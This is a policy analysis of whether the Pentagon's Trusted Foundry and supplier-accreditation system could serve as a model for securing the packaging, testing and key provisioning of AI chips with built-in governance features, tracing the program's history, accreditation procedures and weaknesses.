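# Trusted foundries and accredited suppliers as models for securing the assembly of governed AI chips

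## Governed AI chips and the steps that make them

A trusted foundry is a chip factory that a government has examined and approved for making sensitive parts. An accredited supplier is a company site with the same kind of approval for a specific service, such as design, manufacture, packaging or testing. The US Department of Defense (DoD) has bought sensitive custom chips from such suppliers since 2004. Researchers and some lawmakers now want the processors in AI data centres to carry built-in features that report or limit their use. One possible way to make sure that the chips leave the factory with those features intact is to use the DoD's method and accredit the sites that package the chips, test them and load their keys.

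A governed AI chip is a data-centre AI processor with built-in features that report or limit its use. Three such features recur in the proposals. With location verification, the chip answers a timed message, or "ping", from servers at known places. Because no signal travels faster than light, the delay puts an upper bound on the chip's distance from each server, which can be enough to show that it is not in China. With offline licensing, the chip needs a valid licence, which it uses up as it computes, and it slows down or stops when the licence runs out. With training-compute reporting, the chip counts the operations used to train an AI model and signs the total, so that a regulator can check a developer's figure without seeing the model.

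*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), covers both licences and verified reports of training runs. In *Location Verification for AI Chips*, published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), Brass and Aarne argued for timed pings and judged that software alone could verify a chip's location this way fairly cheaply.

By late 2026, location checking had reached customers in a modest form. NVIDIA introduced Fleet Intelligence, an optional monitoring service, in 2025. On 30 November 2026, it announced that it would require the service for non-US "neoclouds", companies whose main business is renting out AI processors. At the time, the service covered over 100,000 processors, roughly the number that *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gave as an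 example of what one leading developer uses to train its systems.

The service uses a small program on the host computer to read the processor's condition and send it to NVIDIA. For the integrity check, the program collects measurements from the processor, signed with a certificate stored on the device, and NVIDIA compares them with the expected values. The program is read-only, so it can report a problem but cannot slow or stop the processor. The signed check works on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations but not on the older Hopper. It is trustworthy only if the certificate and its key were put into the chip correctly.

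In *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen concluded that checking chips' locations with pings, backed by physical inspections, would give enforcers useful leads at a feasible cost, but that the method has serious shortcomings which have received too little attention. A bill to require location checks was still before the US Congress in November, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

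Licensing and compute reporting are further off. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) sorted 20 mechanisms by readiness and placed on-chip compute counting and hardware-enforced licensing among those that still need research. NVIDIA's H100 processor already has counters for arithmetic operations, though engineers built them for debugging and firmware can access them. Researchers at RAND, a US research institute, have described a processor that falls to 1% of its normal performance when its licence expires, and Intel has sold a product that unlocks chip features in a similar way. Nobody has yet shown that such a mechanism can withstand a determined owner with physical access to the chip. *The Closing Window* (August 2026) also puts chip monitoring at the prototype and demonstration stage.

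### From design file to data centre

A governed chip would come off the same production lines as any other AI processor, and many companies would take part in making it. First, engineers at a chip designer such as Nvidia describe the circuits in code, buy some ready-made blocks from other firms, and use specialist software to turn the description into a layout, a file of shapes for every layer of the chip. One of the blocks is the root of trust, which holds the chip's secret key and checks its firmware (the low-level code that starts and runs the device). A mask shop, which may belong to the factory or to an independent firm, then writes the pattern of each layer onto a plate. The factory uses those plates to print the circuits on every chip in the production run.

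The next step is wafer fabrication, in which a foundry, a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs, uses the masks to print the layers onto silicon discs called wafers. This takes months. For the leading AI processors, the foundry is nearly always TSMC in Taiwan; *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes the frontier chain as essentially Nvidia for design and TSMC for fabrication. Each wafer holds a few dozen individual chips, called dies. Before the dies are cut apart, the foundry or an outside test company touches fine needles to each one, runs electrical patterns through it and records whether it works.

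Packaging turns good dies into a usable part. An AI processor needs very fast memory close by, so the packaging plant mounts one or more processor dies beside stacks of memory on a base that carries the dense wiring between them. TSMC does much of this itself, and the rest goes to outsourced semiconductor assembly and test companies (OSATs), which package and test chips for others. The memory stacks come from other manufacturers, chiefly SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, so packaging is the first step that combines parts from several companies. An OSAT or a specialist test house then runs the final test on the finished package, at high temperature and full speed, and sorts it by grade.

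Provisioning gives the chip its identity, keys, permanent settings and first firmware. The designer typically decides what to write to the chip, but a technician at a foundry or test company may run the machine that writes it. This can happen at wafer test, at final test or later. Many of the settings are stored in fuses, microscopic switches that cannot be reset once blown. Ansari, citing RAND's work, notes that the keys anchoring the H100's root of trust go into fuses during manufacture.

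After that, a contract electronics manufacturer solders the package onto a circuit board with its power supply and other components. A server maker fits the boards into machines with network cards and cooling, loads more firmware, tests the result and ships it to the data centre.

Where a governance feature enters this sequence depends on its design. A "guarantee processor", which monitors how an AI chip is used, could be built into the main chip or added afterwards. Petrie and Aarne (2025) compared these options in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. A guarantee processor on the main chip is made with the same masks as the rest of the chip, so a thief can't take dies off the line before they have one. But they estimated that chips with this design would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older ones in frontier work. That includes one to four years to change the designs,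 followed by the time it takes for the previous generation to fall out of use. A retrofitted part, such as a replacement network card, could arrive much sooner, but it would need extra supply-chain security because someone has to attach it to every processor after manufacture and an attacker may find it easier to remove.

### What must stay intact and what must stay secret

Security engineers usually aim to protect three properties. Confidentiality means only authorised people can read something. Integrity means nobody has changed it without authority. Availability means it is there and working when its users need it. The relative importance of these properties varies by product. The circuit design of a custom chip in a weapon may itself be secret, and a military buyer also worries whether anyone will still make the part in ten years.

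A governed AI chip depends heavily on integrity. If the counter undercounts or the licence check always passes, the feature is worthless, however well the designer has kept the blueprints secret. It may even be better to publish the designs of the governance circuits. Petrie and Aarne want their guarantee processor to be open source so that governments that distrust one another can check it for backdoors.

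A chip's signing key must stay secret because a remote regulator never sees the chip, only messages signed with that key. Anyone who copies the key can sign messages on an ordinary computer and report that a processor is idle in Texas when it is busy somewhere else. Petrie and Aarne make confidential storage a design requirement partly for this reason. Availability matters too, but mostly to the owner, since a chip that has shut down can't be used to break rules about training. Shutdowns over false alarms cost the owner money, and operators will resist a feature that causes them often.

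### Four kinds of bad part

Several things can go wrong with a chip on its way to a customer, and they are worth distinguishing because their remedies differ.

A hardware trojan is a hidden malicious change to a chip's circuits. On a governed chip, it might be a few gates that freeze the compute counter when a certain pattern of data arrives. Ansari regards compromise of the supply chain as a more serious threat from states than tampering with individual chips. A state laboratory can open a chip, probe it and even rewire it with an ion beam, but doing that to thousands of chips one at a time is prohibitively expensive, whereas a backdoor inserted during design, fabrication or packaging reaches a whole production run.

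A counterfeit is a part sold as something it is not, such as a used chip relabelled as new or a cheap model marked as an expensive one. Signed identity checks work rather well against counterfeits as long as the keys stay secret, because a fake without a valid key can't pass them.

A diverted part is genuine and works as designed but has gone to the wrong owner, so examining it would reveal no fault. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) describes one report of a smuggler who got 2,400 AI processors into China. A front company in Malaysia bought them through a reseller, and the smuggler installed them in a data centre there to deceive inspectors before sending them on. Diversion can also happen during production, when dies or packages disappear before receiving their governance hardware or settings.

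Finally, a chip with the right circuits can still be wrongly provisioned. A debugging port that should be permanently closed may still be open, a technician may have skipped the fuse that makes the licence compulsory, or two chips may hold the same key. Such a chip looks the same as a good one and may pass every performance test. Carelessness can cause these faults as easily as bribery can, and the customer may have no reason to complain about them.

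### Who vouches for the chip as it left the factory

Designers of governance hardware have mostly worried about the owner, who has the chip for years and may want to defeat its controls. For example, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)*, a memo of August 2024, proposes a secure processor that checks computations against an updatable set of rules, with sensors that detect intrusion and a mechanism, possibly a small incendiary charge, that permanently disables the device. The aim is to leave no technically workable bypass short of destroying the device, even through sophisticated physical tampering. The design depends on a "securely assembled chassis" to house the processor, but a footnote puts securing the assembly chain out of scope, giving factory inspections and the tracing of components in transit between factories as examples of what that would involve.

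For Ansari, governance requires only that circumvention cost commercial evaders more than compliance would, and that attacks by states leave traces an inspector can find later. The chips need not be tamper-proof. The model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which tries to make theft of nuclear material detectable rather than impossible. In 2024, CNAS had already suggested tamper-evident chips as a feasible next step. Petrie and Aarne also accept tamper evidence for verifying what a developer has done, but for promises about future use they want an enclosure that disables the processor before an attacker can get round the rules.

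The lower bar seems more realistic, but it relies more on the factory. An inspector checks for tampering by comparing a chip with its original state, so someone has to know what that state was. A chip that left the factory with a trojan or an open debugging port will show no sign of tampering, because nobody has altered it since.

There are two broad strategies for gaining that confidence. An authority can approve a site by examining the factory's ownership, staff, premises and procedures, and then rely on what the factory makes. Or a buyer can assume that no site is safe and examine the chip itself, along with the data from its production. Neither strategy covers every threat. No test of the finished chip will reveal that a technician copied a key during provisioning, because copying leaves the chip unchanged. The only defence is to control the room, the machine and the people. Approving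 a packaging plant, on the other hand, does not stop it from assembling a die that arrived with a trojan already in it.

Site approval is somewhat easier for AI chips because few are made and their supply chain is narrow. O'Gara and colleagues cite an estimate that high-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023, or fewer than one in 400,000, and *The Closing Window* points out that a narrow supply chain leaves fewer facilities to monitor. But the supply chain is most concentrated in design and fabrication. Testing, board assembly and server building involve more companies in more countries, and the parts travel between them. Chip companies used to deal with this by sending employees to watch a production run and follow every sealed crate to its destination, which Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*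 describes as expensive and open to abuse. The DoD has approved sites through its Trusted Foundry program since 2004 and, since 2020, has also judged some commercial chips by evidence about the parts themselves.

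## Two decades of the Pentagon's Trusted Foundry

Before the US government approved private companies' chip plants, it had its own. The National Security Agency (NSA) opened a plant at Fort Meade, Maryland, in about 1990, and the chipmaker National Semiconductor ran it. A chip plant needs new equipment every few years to keep up with the technology. According to the trade publication I-Connect007, the cost of re-equipping the plant kept rising, and the government eventually shut it.

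Meanwhile, commercial chipmaking was moving to Asia, and defence officials worried that a foreign plant might leak a secret design or insert a hardware trojan. *A Recent History of US Semiconductor Policy, 1980-2025* (Blessing, 2025) traces the Trusted Foundry program to 2003, when Deputy Secretary of Defense Paul Wolfowitz called for a strategy to secure the chips in weapons, intelligence and communication systems. *Trusted IC Supplier Accreditation Program*, an archived Defense Acquisition University page for DoD's buyers, dates the strategy to October 2003.

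DoD and the NSA started the program in 2004. A new NSA office, the Trusted Access Program Office (TAPO), managed a contract with IBM, then the only US-based company able to make leading-edge chips under the security conditions that DoD and the intelligence agencies wanted. Blessing describes a ten-year contract, while government auditors described an annual one. Both could be right if DoD renewed the contract each year for a decade.

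The contract gave DoD secure production and a place in the foundry's queue. Military programs order chips in small numbers, and a commercial foundry has little reason to interrupt a profitable run for them. TAPO pools orders from across the government and can put several customers' designs on one wafer, so they share the cost of the masks. The Defense Microelectronics Activity (DMEA), the DoD agency that now runs the program, still presents guaranteed access for low-volume buyers as the program's distinctive benefit on its current web page, *Trusted Supplier Program*.

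In 2006 the program began to admit companies with older manufacturing processes, and it soon also covered design, packaging and testing. Accreditation allowed these companies to bid for sensitive work but guaranteed them no orders. Since 2012, DoD policy has required buyers to get chips custom-made for military use from accredited suppliers. The rule does not cover ordinary commercial parts, which make up the vast majority of the microelectronics in DoD systems. An army office could buy a computer with the latest commercial processor throughout this period, so the history that follows is about custom chips.

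### A list of 64 with one leading-edge supplier

By August 2014, DMEA had accredited 64 suppliers. Fifteen besides IBM could fabricate chips, but only IBM had leading-edge technology that met DoD's needs. Industry officials said they made little use of the other fifteen for that reason.

That October, IBM announced that it would transfer its chip plants to GlobalFoundries, a US-based manufacturer whose main investor was Mubadala, an investment arm of the United Arab Emirates government. IBM wanted to leave the business and paid GlobalFoundries $1.5 billion to take it. The transfer needed clearance from the federal committee that screens foreign investments. As a condition, DoD had to move IBM's contract to GlobalFoundries' US subsidiary, with the option to renew it each year until 2023. The companies completed the deal in July 2015.

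Production continued, but the sale showed how exposed DoD had become. At the House Armed Services Committee's October 2015 hearing, *Assessing DOD's Assured Access to Microelectronics in Support of U.S. National Security* (2015), Andre Gudger, the official responsible for industrial policy, estimated that losing access to the former IBM plants would cost DoD more than $1 billion. Because a chip is designed for one company's manufacturing process, engineers would have had to redesign each part for another's, make prototypes and qualify it again for the weapon or satellite that used it.

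The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, blamed DoD for having no alternative ready. In *Trusted Defense Microelectronics*, GAO's testimony to the same hearing, Mak (2015) noted that the Defense Science Board, an expert panel, had urged action in 2005. DoD's strategy had focused on integrity and confidentiality and had not addressed the risk of relying on a single company. GAO reviewed the near-term options, including other US-owned plants and plants abroad, and found no substitute for the IBM service.

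The criticism seems fair as far as preparation goes. DoD could have started earlier on designs that move more easily between plants, a subject its researchers were working on by 2015, and spread the cost over a decade. It is less clear that DoD could have found a second factory. GAO itself described IBM as the only suitable US company when the program began, and accrediting more companies with older equipment could not change that.

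The sale also explains why people use the program's name differently. In 2023, at the request of Congress, the Air Force's chief scientist led a panel of 27 experts from government, industry and universities. The panel's report, *NDAA 2023 Mandated Independent Review of USD (R&E) Microelectronics Quantifiable Assurance Effort* (Coleman, 2023), dates "Trusted Foundry" to the IBM sale. It generally uses the term for the service GlobalFoundries has provided since then, which consists of guaranteed access, a government office to manage orders, and extra security steps on a commercial production line. The program is about a decade older and has never been limited to GlobalFoundries. As of September 2023, DMEA's list had 83 accredited suppliers, 16 of them foundries, according to conference slides from NDIA (2023), a defence industry association.

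### From 32 nm to 12 nm

Chipmakers label each generation of manufacturing process in nanometres (nm). The figure no longer measures any particular part of the chip, but a smaller number still generally means more transistors in the same area and less energy per calculation. AI processors depend on both, so their designers tend to move to new processes early.

When the program began, IBM's plants were close to the commercial frontier. By 2015, GAO's definition of "leading-edge" was out of date. It still included anything at 90 nm or below, a level new processors had reached in 2004, while a Navy engineer at the October hearing put the state of the art at 10 nm.

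*U.S. Paves Roads to Trusted Fabs* (Merritt, 2017) reported in July 2017 that the government was working with a single GlobalFoundries plant, whose most advanced process was 32 nm. That year NVIDIA released the V100, its main processor for AI data centres, on TSMC's 12 nm process. NVIDIA's data-centre processors had moved to 28 nm in 2012, so DoD's custom chips were already about five years behind.

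The National Academies' *Strategies to Enable Assured Access to Semiconductors for the Department of Defense* (2024) puts the program's limit at 90 nm in about 2018, which would make the gap far larger. Merritt's figure is probably more accurate, since it comes from a report written at the time.

DoD hoped to be using leading-edge processes at several plants by 2019, with technical safeguards that would let it trust any foundry. But in August 2018 its existing supplier, GlobalFoundries, stopped developing its 7 nm process and decided to stay at 12 nm and above, so DoD could no longer expect to get leading-edge chips from it. The following year GlobalFoundries agreed to sell the former IBM plant at East Fishkill, New York, to the chipmaker ON Semiconductor. NVIDIA's next large AI processor, the A100 of 2020, used TSMC's 7 nm process.

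GlobalFoundries' newer plant in Malta, New York, made chips at 14 nm and later 12 nm. It met the export rules for military designs in 2020, and DMEA accredited its 12 nm process on 31 March 2023. That accreditation let DoD's approved supply catch up with the V100, almost six years after that chip's launch. By then NVIDIA was selling the H100, which was two full generations ahead and made on a TSMC process in the 4 nm class. Coleman's panel reported in August 2023 that DoD had no official plan to accredit anything more advanced than 12 nm.

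### Intel and the position in late 2026

GlobalFoundries remains the program's main foundry, under a ten-year contract DoD awarded in September 2023. Its accredited plants are in Malta, New York, and Burlington, Vermont. GlobalFoundries' *From Fab to the Field*, published in early 2026, describes Malta's most advanced process only as "1X", meaning between 10 and 19 nm, which fits the 12 nm accreditation. The company promotes these plants for radar, satellite links, avionics and power electronics. Many such parts must survive radiation or handle high frequencies, and a finer process would help them little.

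For finer processes, DoD has turned to Intel, which for most of its history made chips almost entirely to its own designs. In 2021, DoD chose the company for Rapid Assured Microelectronics Prototypes – Commercial (RAMP-C), a program meant to give defence contractors access to a commercial US plant at the leading edge. The program used Intel's 18A process, whose name stands for 18 ångströms, or 1.8 nm.

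Chip designers work from a foundry's design kit, the files and rules describing what the plant can make, and they are reluctant to spend money on a new foundry's kit while it is still changing. Through RAMP-C, DoD paid them to try Intel's. According to Tom's Hardware's *Intel closes out RAMP-C production pilot that paid Nvidia and others*, the participants included NVIDIA, Microsoft, IBM and Qualcomm, and later the defence contractors Boeing and Northrop Grumman. The designers got funded test chips, and Intel learned how its process compared on power, performance, area and cost.

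Intel (2026) announced on 28 July 2026 that the program was complete. By then, defence contractors had designed and tested early product prototypes. The next step is Secure Enclave, a project to expand production of leading-edge chips for the US government. Intel (2024) reported that the project was awarded up to $3 billion under the CHIPS and Science Act, the 2022 law that subsidises US chipmaking.

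It is unclear whether DMEA has accredited any site for processes below 12 nm. Intel and the DoD official it quotes both call its 18A production "trusted", but the July announcement does not mention accreditation. According to a summary on DMEA's home page, IBM received accreditation for security services tailored to an unnamed "U.S.-based advanced microelectronics manufacturer". That manufacturer could well be Intel, but the accreditation covers IBM's services and would not by itself make the manufacturer's plant an accredited foundry. The most advanced process with publicly confirmed accreditation is still 12 nm, while NVIDIA's latest AI processors, the Rubin generation, use a TSMC process in the 3 nm class.

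DoD's new supplier, Intel, also has too few outside customers, as IBM's chip business did. In the second quarter of 2026, Intel's foundry division earned $293 million from them, about 5% of its revenue, and made an operating loss of $2.1 billion. *Intel signs first outside customer for its 18A chip process* (Rojas, 2026) reported that Intel's chief executive said in November that the company had just signed its first outside customer for 18A, without naming it. NVIDIA has bought $5 billion of Intel's shares but has not committed to having Intel make its processors. If DoD comes to rely on 18A for its most advanced custom chips, it will again have one US source whose future depends on commercial business that DoD does not control.

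### Accreditation or economics?

DoD might have fallen behind even without a rule requiring approved sites, because it was a small customer in an industry whose factories kept getting more expensive. The history therefore doesn't clearly show that insisting on approved sites leaves a buyer with old technology.

The economic case is strong. Gudger told the House Armed Services Committee in 2015 that DoD accounted for less than 1% of the chip market and that updating a plant cost $5 billion to $10 billion. His colleague Kristen Baldwin said that the number of leading-edge foundries had fallen from about ten to four in a decade. A new advanced plant now costs tens of billions of dollars. Military orders could not plausibly have been large enough to make GlobalFoundries finish its 7 nm process or IBM keep its plants. The NSA's plant at Fort Meade had the same difficulty in the 1990s, although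 no accreditation scheme was involved.

The National Academies committee noted that, apart from the expense of a plant, developing an advanced chip can cost up to a billion dollars, which makes sense only if the designer expects to sell a great many. A military program that raised its order from 10,000 chips to 100,000 would still be buying far too few. The committee thought that DoD would struggle to produce competitive designs on the newest processes even if a modern plant made them for free. This is probably the best reason to doubt that dropping the rule would have closed the gap.

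Some of the delay is harder to explain by economics, though. GlobalFoundries says it has more than a decade of manufacturing experience with the family of processes it runs at Malta, which puts the start in about 2016. DMEA accredited the plant in 2023. For roughly seven years, DoD's supplier was making 14 nm and 12 nm chips for commercial customers on US soil while the accredited process stayed at 32 nm. The plant was already paid for, so the remaining work was to meet the export rules, add the security measures and get approval.

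A chip for military satellite-navigation receivers shows how the rule worked in practice. The program needed a process that no accredited supplier offered, and studies by the program and its contractors found no other technical solution. Senior officials refused to exempt it. The program's managers then wrote a detailed case that other safeguards could protect the chip at a commercial foundry. After they circulated it to DoD laboratories and research agencies, the office that had refused the exemption approved it as a pilot. The managers also had to show that the chip did not fall under the export controls on weapons. They argued that the foundry would never see the chip's military features, because these would be loaded at another site after manufacture, and the State Department agreed. According to Coleman's panel, getting access to the process took more than two years.

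The rule may also have discouraged suppliers. The National Academies committee found that leading chip companies do not seek DoD's business and sometimes avoid it because of its security requirements, slow purchasing, export restrictions and small orders. Coleman's panel also objected that the older method relies on vetted people watching over the work, which adds cost but little security in the newest plants because they are so heavily automated.

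The two causes also reinforce each other. An accredited plant must pay for security measures that its commercial customers may not want, and DoD's small orders bring in little revenue to cover them. GlobalFoundries might have sought approval for Malta years sooner if DoD had been a large customer. If DoD's orders had been large enough, several companies might have competed for approval.

Roughly speaking, approval and export rules account for most of the gap that DoD could have closed in 2017, because the approved process was 32 nm while a US plant owned by the same company was already working at 14 nm. The rules account for much less of the gap below 12 nm. GlobalFoundries had stopped pursuing more advanced processes, Intel was not yet a serious contract manufacturer, and the leading foundries did their most advanced work in Taiwan and South Korea. At these sizes, the approval policy mattered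 mainly because it kept DoD from placing custom orders abroad. Without it, DoD could have used TSMC, but design costs would have deterred most weapons programs.

A scheme for governed AI chips would have more bargaining power than DoD had. AI processors sell for tens of thousands of dollars each, and their designers are among TSMC's most important customers. If those designers needed accredited sites to sell their chips, suppliers would have a strong commercial reason to apply. But the scheme could tolerate less delay. A weapon may use the same chip for decades, whereas NVIDIA has released a new generation of AI processors about every two years. A wait as long as Malta's would leave the accredited line three generations behind.

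## How a supplier is accredited and kept accredited

DMEA accredits a site for named services, and the approval does not cover the company's other sites. Mercury Systems, which makes electronics for military sensors, had a plant in Phoenix, Arizona, accredited as a broker and for packaging, assembly and test. To offer trusted chip design from Chelmsford, Massachusetts, it needed a separate accreditation for that site. The site received it in early 2017, according to Global Military Communications' *US Department of Defense expands Mercury Systems trusted supplier accreditation* (2017).

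DMEA accredits eight types of service: design, aggregation, brokering, mask manufacturing, foundry work, post-processing, packaging and assembly, and test. An aggregator pools customers' designs on one wafer, as TAPO does. A broker arranges work at other suppliers for the buyer. Post-processing is work done on a finished wafer before packaging, such as adding the solder bumps that will connect each die. Provisioning is not on the list, so a site that only loads keys and blows fuses would have no obvious type of accreditation to apply for.

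The number of accredited sites rose from 64 in August 2014 to 78 in October 2016 and has changed little since. SMT007 Magazine's *Defense Speak Interpreted* still gave 78 in 2020. The number peaked at 83 in September 2023, and *Trusted Access to Microelectronics* (Glum, 2024) later put it at 81. The 83 sites belonged to 51 companies, four government organisations and three universities, and held 193 approvals between them, according to *Building Mission Assurance with Trusted Suppliers* (Chesebrough, 2023), a slide deck from a contractor that handles outreach for DMEA.

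In October 2017, 30 of the 77 accredited sites were approved for packaging and 24 for test, including 17 approved for both. Most belonged to defence contractors, government laboratories or small specialist firms. ASE and Amkor, the largest outsourced semiconductor assembly and test companies, had none. One packaging site, IBM's plant in Bromont, Quebec, was outside the United States.

Companies often announce that they have reached "Category 1A", which they call the highest level, but DMEA's program page does not define its categories. The best public clue is from 2016, when a broker called Jazz Semiconductor Trusted Foundry offered a Category 1B manufacturing process that DMEA had approved only for unclassified work. Category 1A therefore seems to mean that a site may also handle classified designs.

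### From application to annual review

DMEA defines trust as confidence based on assessing "the integrity of the people and processes" behind a part. It expects an accredited source to keep an unbroken chain of custody, prevent tampering, protect chips from reverse engineering and face no reasonable threat to its supply. An assessor checks for these things in how a site works and need not verify them in a finished chip.

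A company first applies for accreditation to provide particular services at a particular site. This scope determines what the company must show. A test house must control its test programs and results, while a packaging plant must also account for every die it receives.

The site and its key staff then need security clearances from the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which oversees contractors that handle classified information. A facility clearance allows a company to hold such information at a site, and an individual gets a personnel clearance after a background investigation. Companies usually get clearances because they have won classified work. The Department of Defense's *Protection of Mission Critical Functions to Achieve Trusted Systems and Networks* (2024), better known as Instruction 5200.44, also allows DCSA to grant them when DMEA requests them for an accreditation.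 That presumably helps a packaging company that has no classified contract yet.

An application can fail early because of who owns the company. According to Glum, DMEA's model allows only companies that are wholly owned and operating in the "five eyes" countries: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. This limit can be relaxed, as it was for GlobalFoundries, which has an Emirati investor. The committee that screened the IBM deal required a proxy board of approved US citizens to run the US business. No such arrangement is on record for a plant in Taiwan, where most leading AI processors are made.

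DMEA also examines the site's management systems. *Building Mission Assurance with Trusted Suppliers* (Chesebrough, 2024) lists quality management, configuration management, process controls, and internal and external audits among the requirements. Configuration management means knowing which version of a design file, machine recipe or test program is in use and who approved the last change. For a governed chip, it is the control most likely to catch a technician loading outdated fuse settings that leave a debugging port open.

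The chain-of-custody plan sets out how the site will track material. Chesebrough describes records of how each item was acquired, moved, handled and disposed of, logs of materials and people, and line-of-sight monitoring. Suppose a foundry sends 500 dies to a packaging plant and 480 working packages come out. The plant should be able to produce the other 20 dies, or the record of their destruction, and name everyone who handled them. If it cannot, someone may have stolen working dies.

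Two agencies then check the site. According to SMT007 Magazine, DMEA audits the procedures and DCSA inspects the building and its security. If DMEA is satisfied, it adds the site and its approved services to a public list, so a buyer can check that a plant's approval covers packaging and not just design.

Instruction 5200.44 requires DMEA to review each accreditation every year. DCSA separately inspects the supplier's site to decide whether it should keep its clearance. DoD guidance generally calls for these security reviews every 12 or 18 months. A supplier that lost its clearance would presumably lose its accreditation too.

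### When DoD must use an accredited supplier

Few companies would seek accreditation if no buyer had to use accredited suppliers. DoD Instruction 5200.44 requires DoD to use them when it buys custom chips, and related services such as packaging, for "applicable systems". These include national security systems, any DoD system where a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability would have a high impact, and other systems that officials judge critical to a military or intelligence mission. The rule also covers custom chips tailored to a specific military use.

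If no accredited supplier is available, the head of the DoD component concerned, such as a military department or defence agency, can approve another source. The component head must first consider the risks, including what intelligence agencies know about the supplier, how well DoD could test the part and what else could reduce the danger.

The rule does not cover the commercial parts that make up most of DoD's chips, and their makers have little reason to seek approval because DoD is such a small customer. DoD must still protect the important commercial parts by checking on suppliers and testing parts. In 2025 it issued a separate instruction, 5200.50, on judging chips by evidence.

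Security is also an argument for treating custom chips differently. A worker packaging a custom military chip may know or guess who the customer is, and the design may reveal what the weapon does. With ordinary memory chips, the worker cannot tell which ones will end up in a missile, and sabotaging the whole batch would mostly affect phones and laptops.

DoD's distinction between custom and commercial chips does not suit governed AI chips. They would be commercial products, so DoD's rule would not apply even when DoD bought them. Yet everyone on the packaging line would know that each chip carried the governance feature, so a saboteur would not have to guess which ones to attack. A government that wanted accredited packaging for these chips would have to write a rule that names the chip models or features it covers.

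### A packaging plant in Florida

SkyWater is a US contract chipmaker with a wafer plant in Minnesota and an advanced packaging site in Florida. DMEA accredited the Florida site in Category 1A in 2024, according to SkyWater Technology's *SkyWater Florida Achieves DMEA Category 1A Trusted Supplier Accreditation*. The site is a useful comparison for AI chips because it packages dies rather than making them and belongs to a commercial manufacturer rather than a weapons company.

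SkyWater took over the site in early 2021, and accreditation followed about three years later. It is unclear how much of that time the assessment took. The company had an advantage because its Minnesota plant had operated under DMEA accreditation since 2010.

Public accounts of these assessments tend to give little detail. When DMEA approved GlobalFoundries' plant in Malta, for example, the trade magazine Semiconductor Digest reported that the company had met requirements for security processes, equipment and oversight to protect sensitive information and keep chips from being compromised. DMEA's general criteria give a better idea of what its assessors would have looked at in Florida. They would have checked that people with security clearances handled trusted orders, that records matched incoming dies with outgoing packages, and that changes to the machines' recipes were controlled. They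 would also have asked how staff kept trusted work apart from commercial work in the same building.

Category 1A accreditation does not show whether a plant could package an AI processor. SkyWater has been developing fan-out packaging in Florida, partly with DoD money. This involves setting dies in a moulded disc and building thin layers of wiring over them that extend past their edges. In a leading AI processor, the base that joins the dies to the memory covers several times the area of a single die. Some of the skills carry over to AI processors, such as placing dies precisely and forming fine wires. But a single bad connection can ruin a package containing thousands of dollars' worth of memory, and the plant would have to avoid such faults while making many thousands of packages a month.

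DMEA's existing list of accredited suppliers contains dozens of packaging sites that have passed a security assessment, but most of them developed around small military orders, which limits the list's usefulness for AI chips. It would probably be easier to teach DMEA's procedures to a plant that already packages AI chips than to teach an accredited plant to package them. However, most plants that package AI chips are in Asia, and many have owners that DMEA's current model would exclude.

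### Where the protection breaks down

The simplest failure occurs when a buyer does not ask for trusted handling. Many accredited sites run ordinary commercial production beside their trusted line. Chesebrough (2022), in *Building Hardware Assurance with Trusted Suppliers*, advises buyers to request the trusted flow explicitly at every stage. If a buyer requests it at the foundry but not at the packaging plant, the chip will receive trusted handling only at the foundry, even though both sites are accredited.

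Instruction 5200.44 applies to DoD's own organisations, not its contractors, so a program office has to write the requirement into its contract, and the contractor has to pass it on to subcontractors. Glum notes that some parts and manufacturing steps are five to twenty tiers below the main contractor, where it can be impossible for DoD to trace every source.

Each accreditation covers work at one address, so dies and packages can still be lost or swapped in transit, even if every site follows the rules. A good chain-of-custody system catches a missing box, but a swap is harder to detect if the replacement has the right label and weight. An accredited broker can manage the whole sequence and compare the records at each end. For an AI chip, that broker would also have to track memory stacks and base layers from suppliers that may have no accreditation.

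A change of ownership can also cause problems, because the new owner can replace the managers, open the records to a foreign parent or cut the security budget. DMEA therefore reviews the supplier again. It re-accredited the Minnesota plant when SkyWater was founded in 2017, according to the trade magazine Defense and Munitions. The plant had previously belonged to Cypress Semiconductor. The former IBM plant at East Fishkill also needed a new accreditation after GlobalFoundries sold it. DMEA approved it under its new owner, now called onsemi, in October 2024, according to SMT007 Magazine's *onsemi East Fishkill Fab Accredited as Trusted Foundry by Department of Defense* (2024). A scheme that depended on three or four packaging plants would need a rule, set in advance, on whether production could continue while a new owner waited for approval.

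Insiders are harder to deal with, because accreditation works by deciding whom to trust. The clearance process screens out some people who are in debt, have close ties to a foreign government or have lied about their past, but it does not stop a cleared engineer from accepting a bribe five years later. DoD requires cleared contractors to run programs to detect insider threats, and colleagues are more likely to notice something wrong when there are logs and line-of-sight monitoring. These rules protect less well against a supervisor who controls both the process and the logs.

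#### Too few inspectors

All these safeguards weaken if nobody rechecks them. GAO's *Industrial Security* (2026), an audit published in April, found that DCSA completed 4,634 security reviews in fiscal year 2025 and was responsible for more than 12,500 cleared facilities. GAO says the agency carries out less than 40% of its required inspections.

Vulnerabilities seem to build up when reviews are late. DCSA officials told the auditors that they find 1.5 to 2.5 times more security vulnerabilities for every year that a review is late. In September 2025, the agency had 1,032 vulnerabilities open. The most common kinds concerned contractors' procedures, staff training and decisions about who may see classified information. These are mostly failures of routine, which is roughly what one would expect where staff no longer anticipate an inspection.

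The agency also recorded 815 security violations that were open at some point during the year, and had closed about 70% of them by September. Contractors reported most of the violations themselves, and many involved classified information found on an unclassified computer. Self-reporting works well for accidents like these, but it is much less likely to reveal a plant manager who is selling dies.

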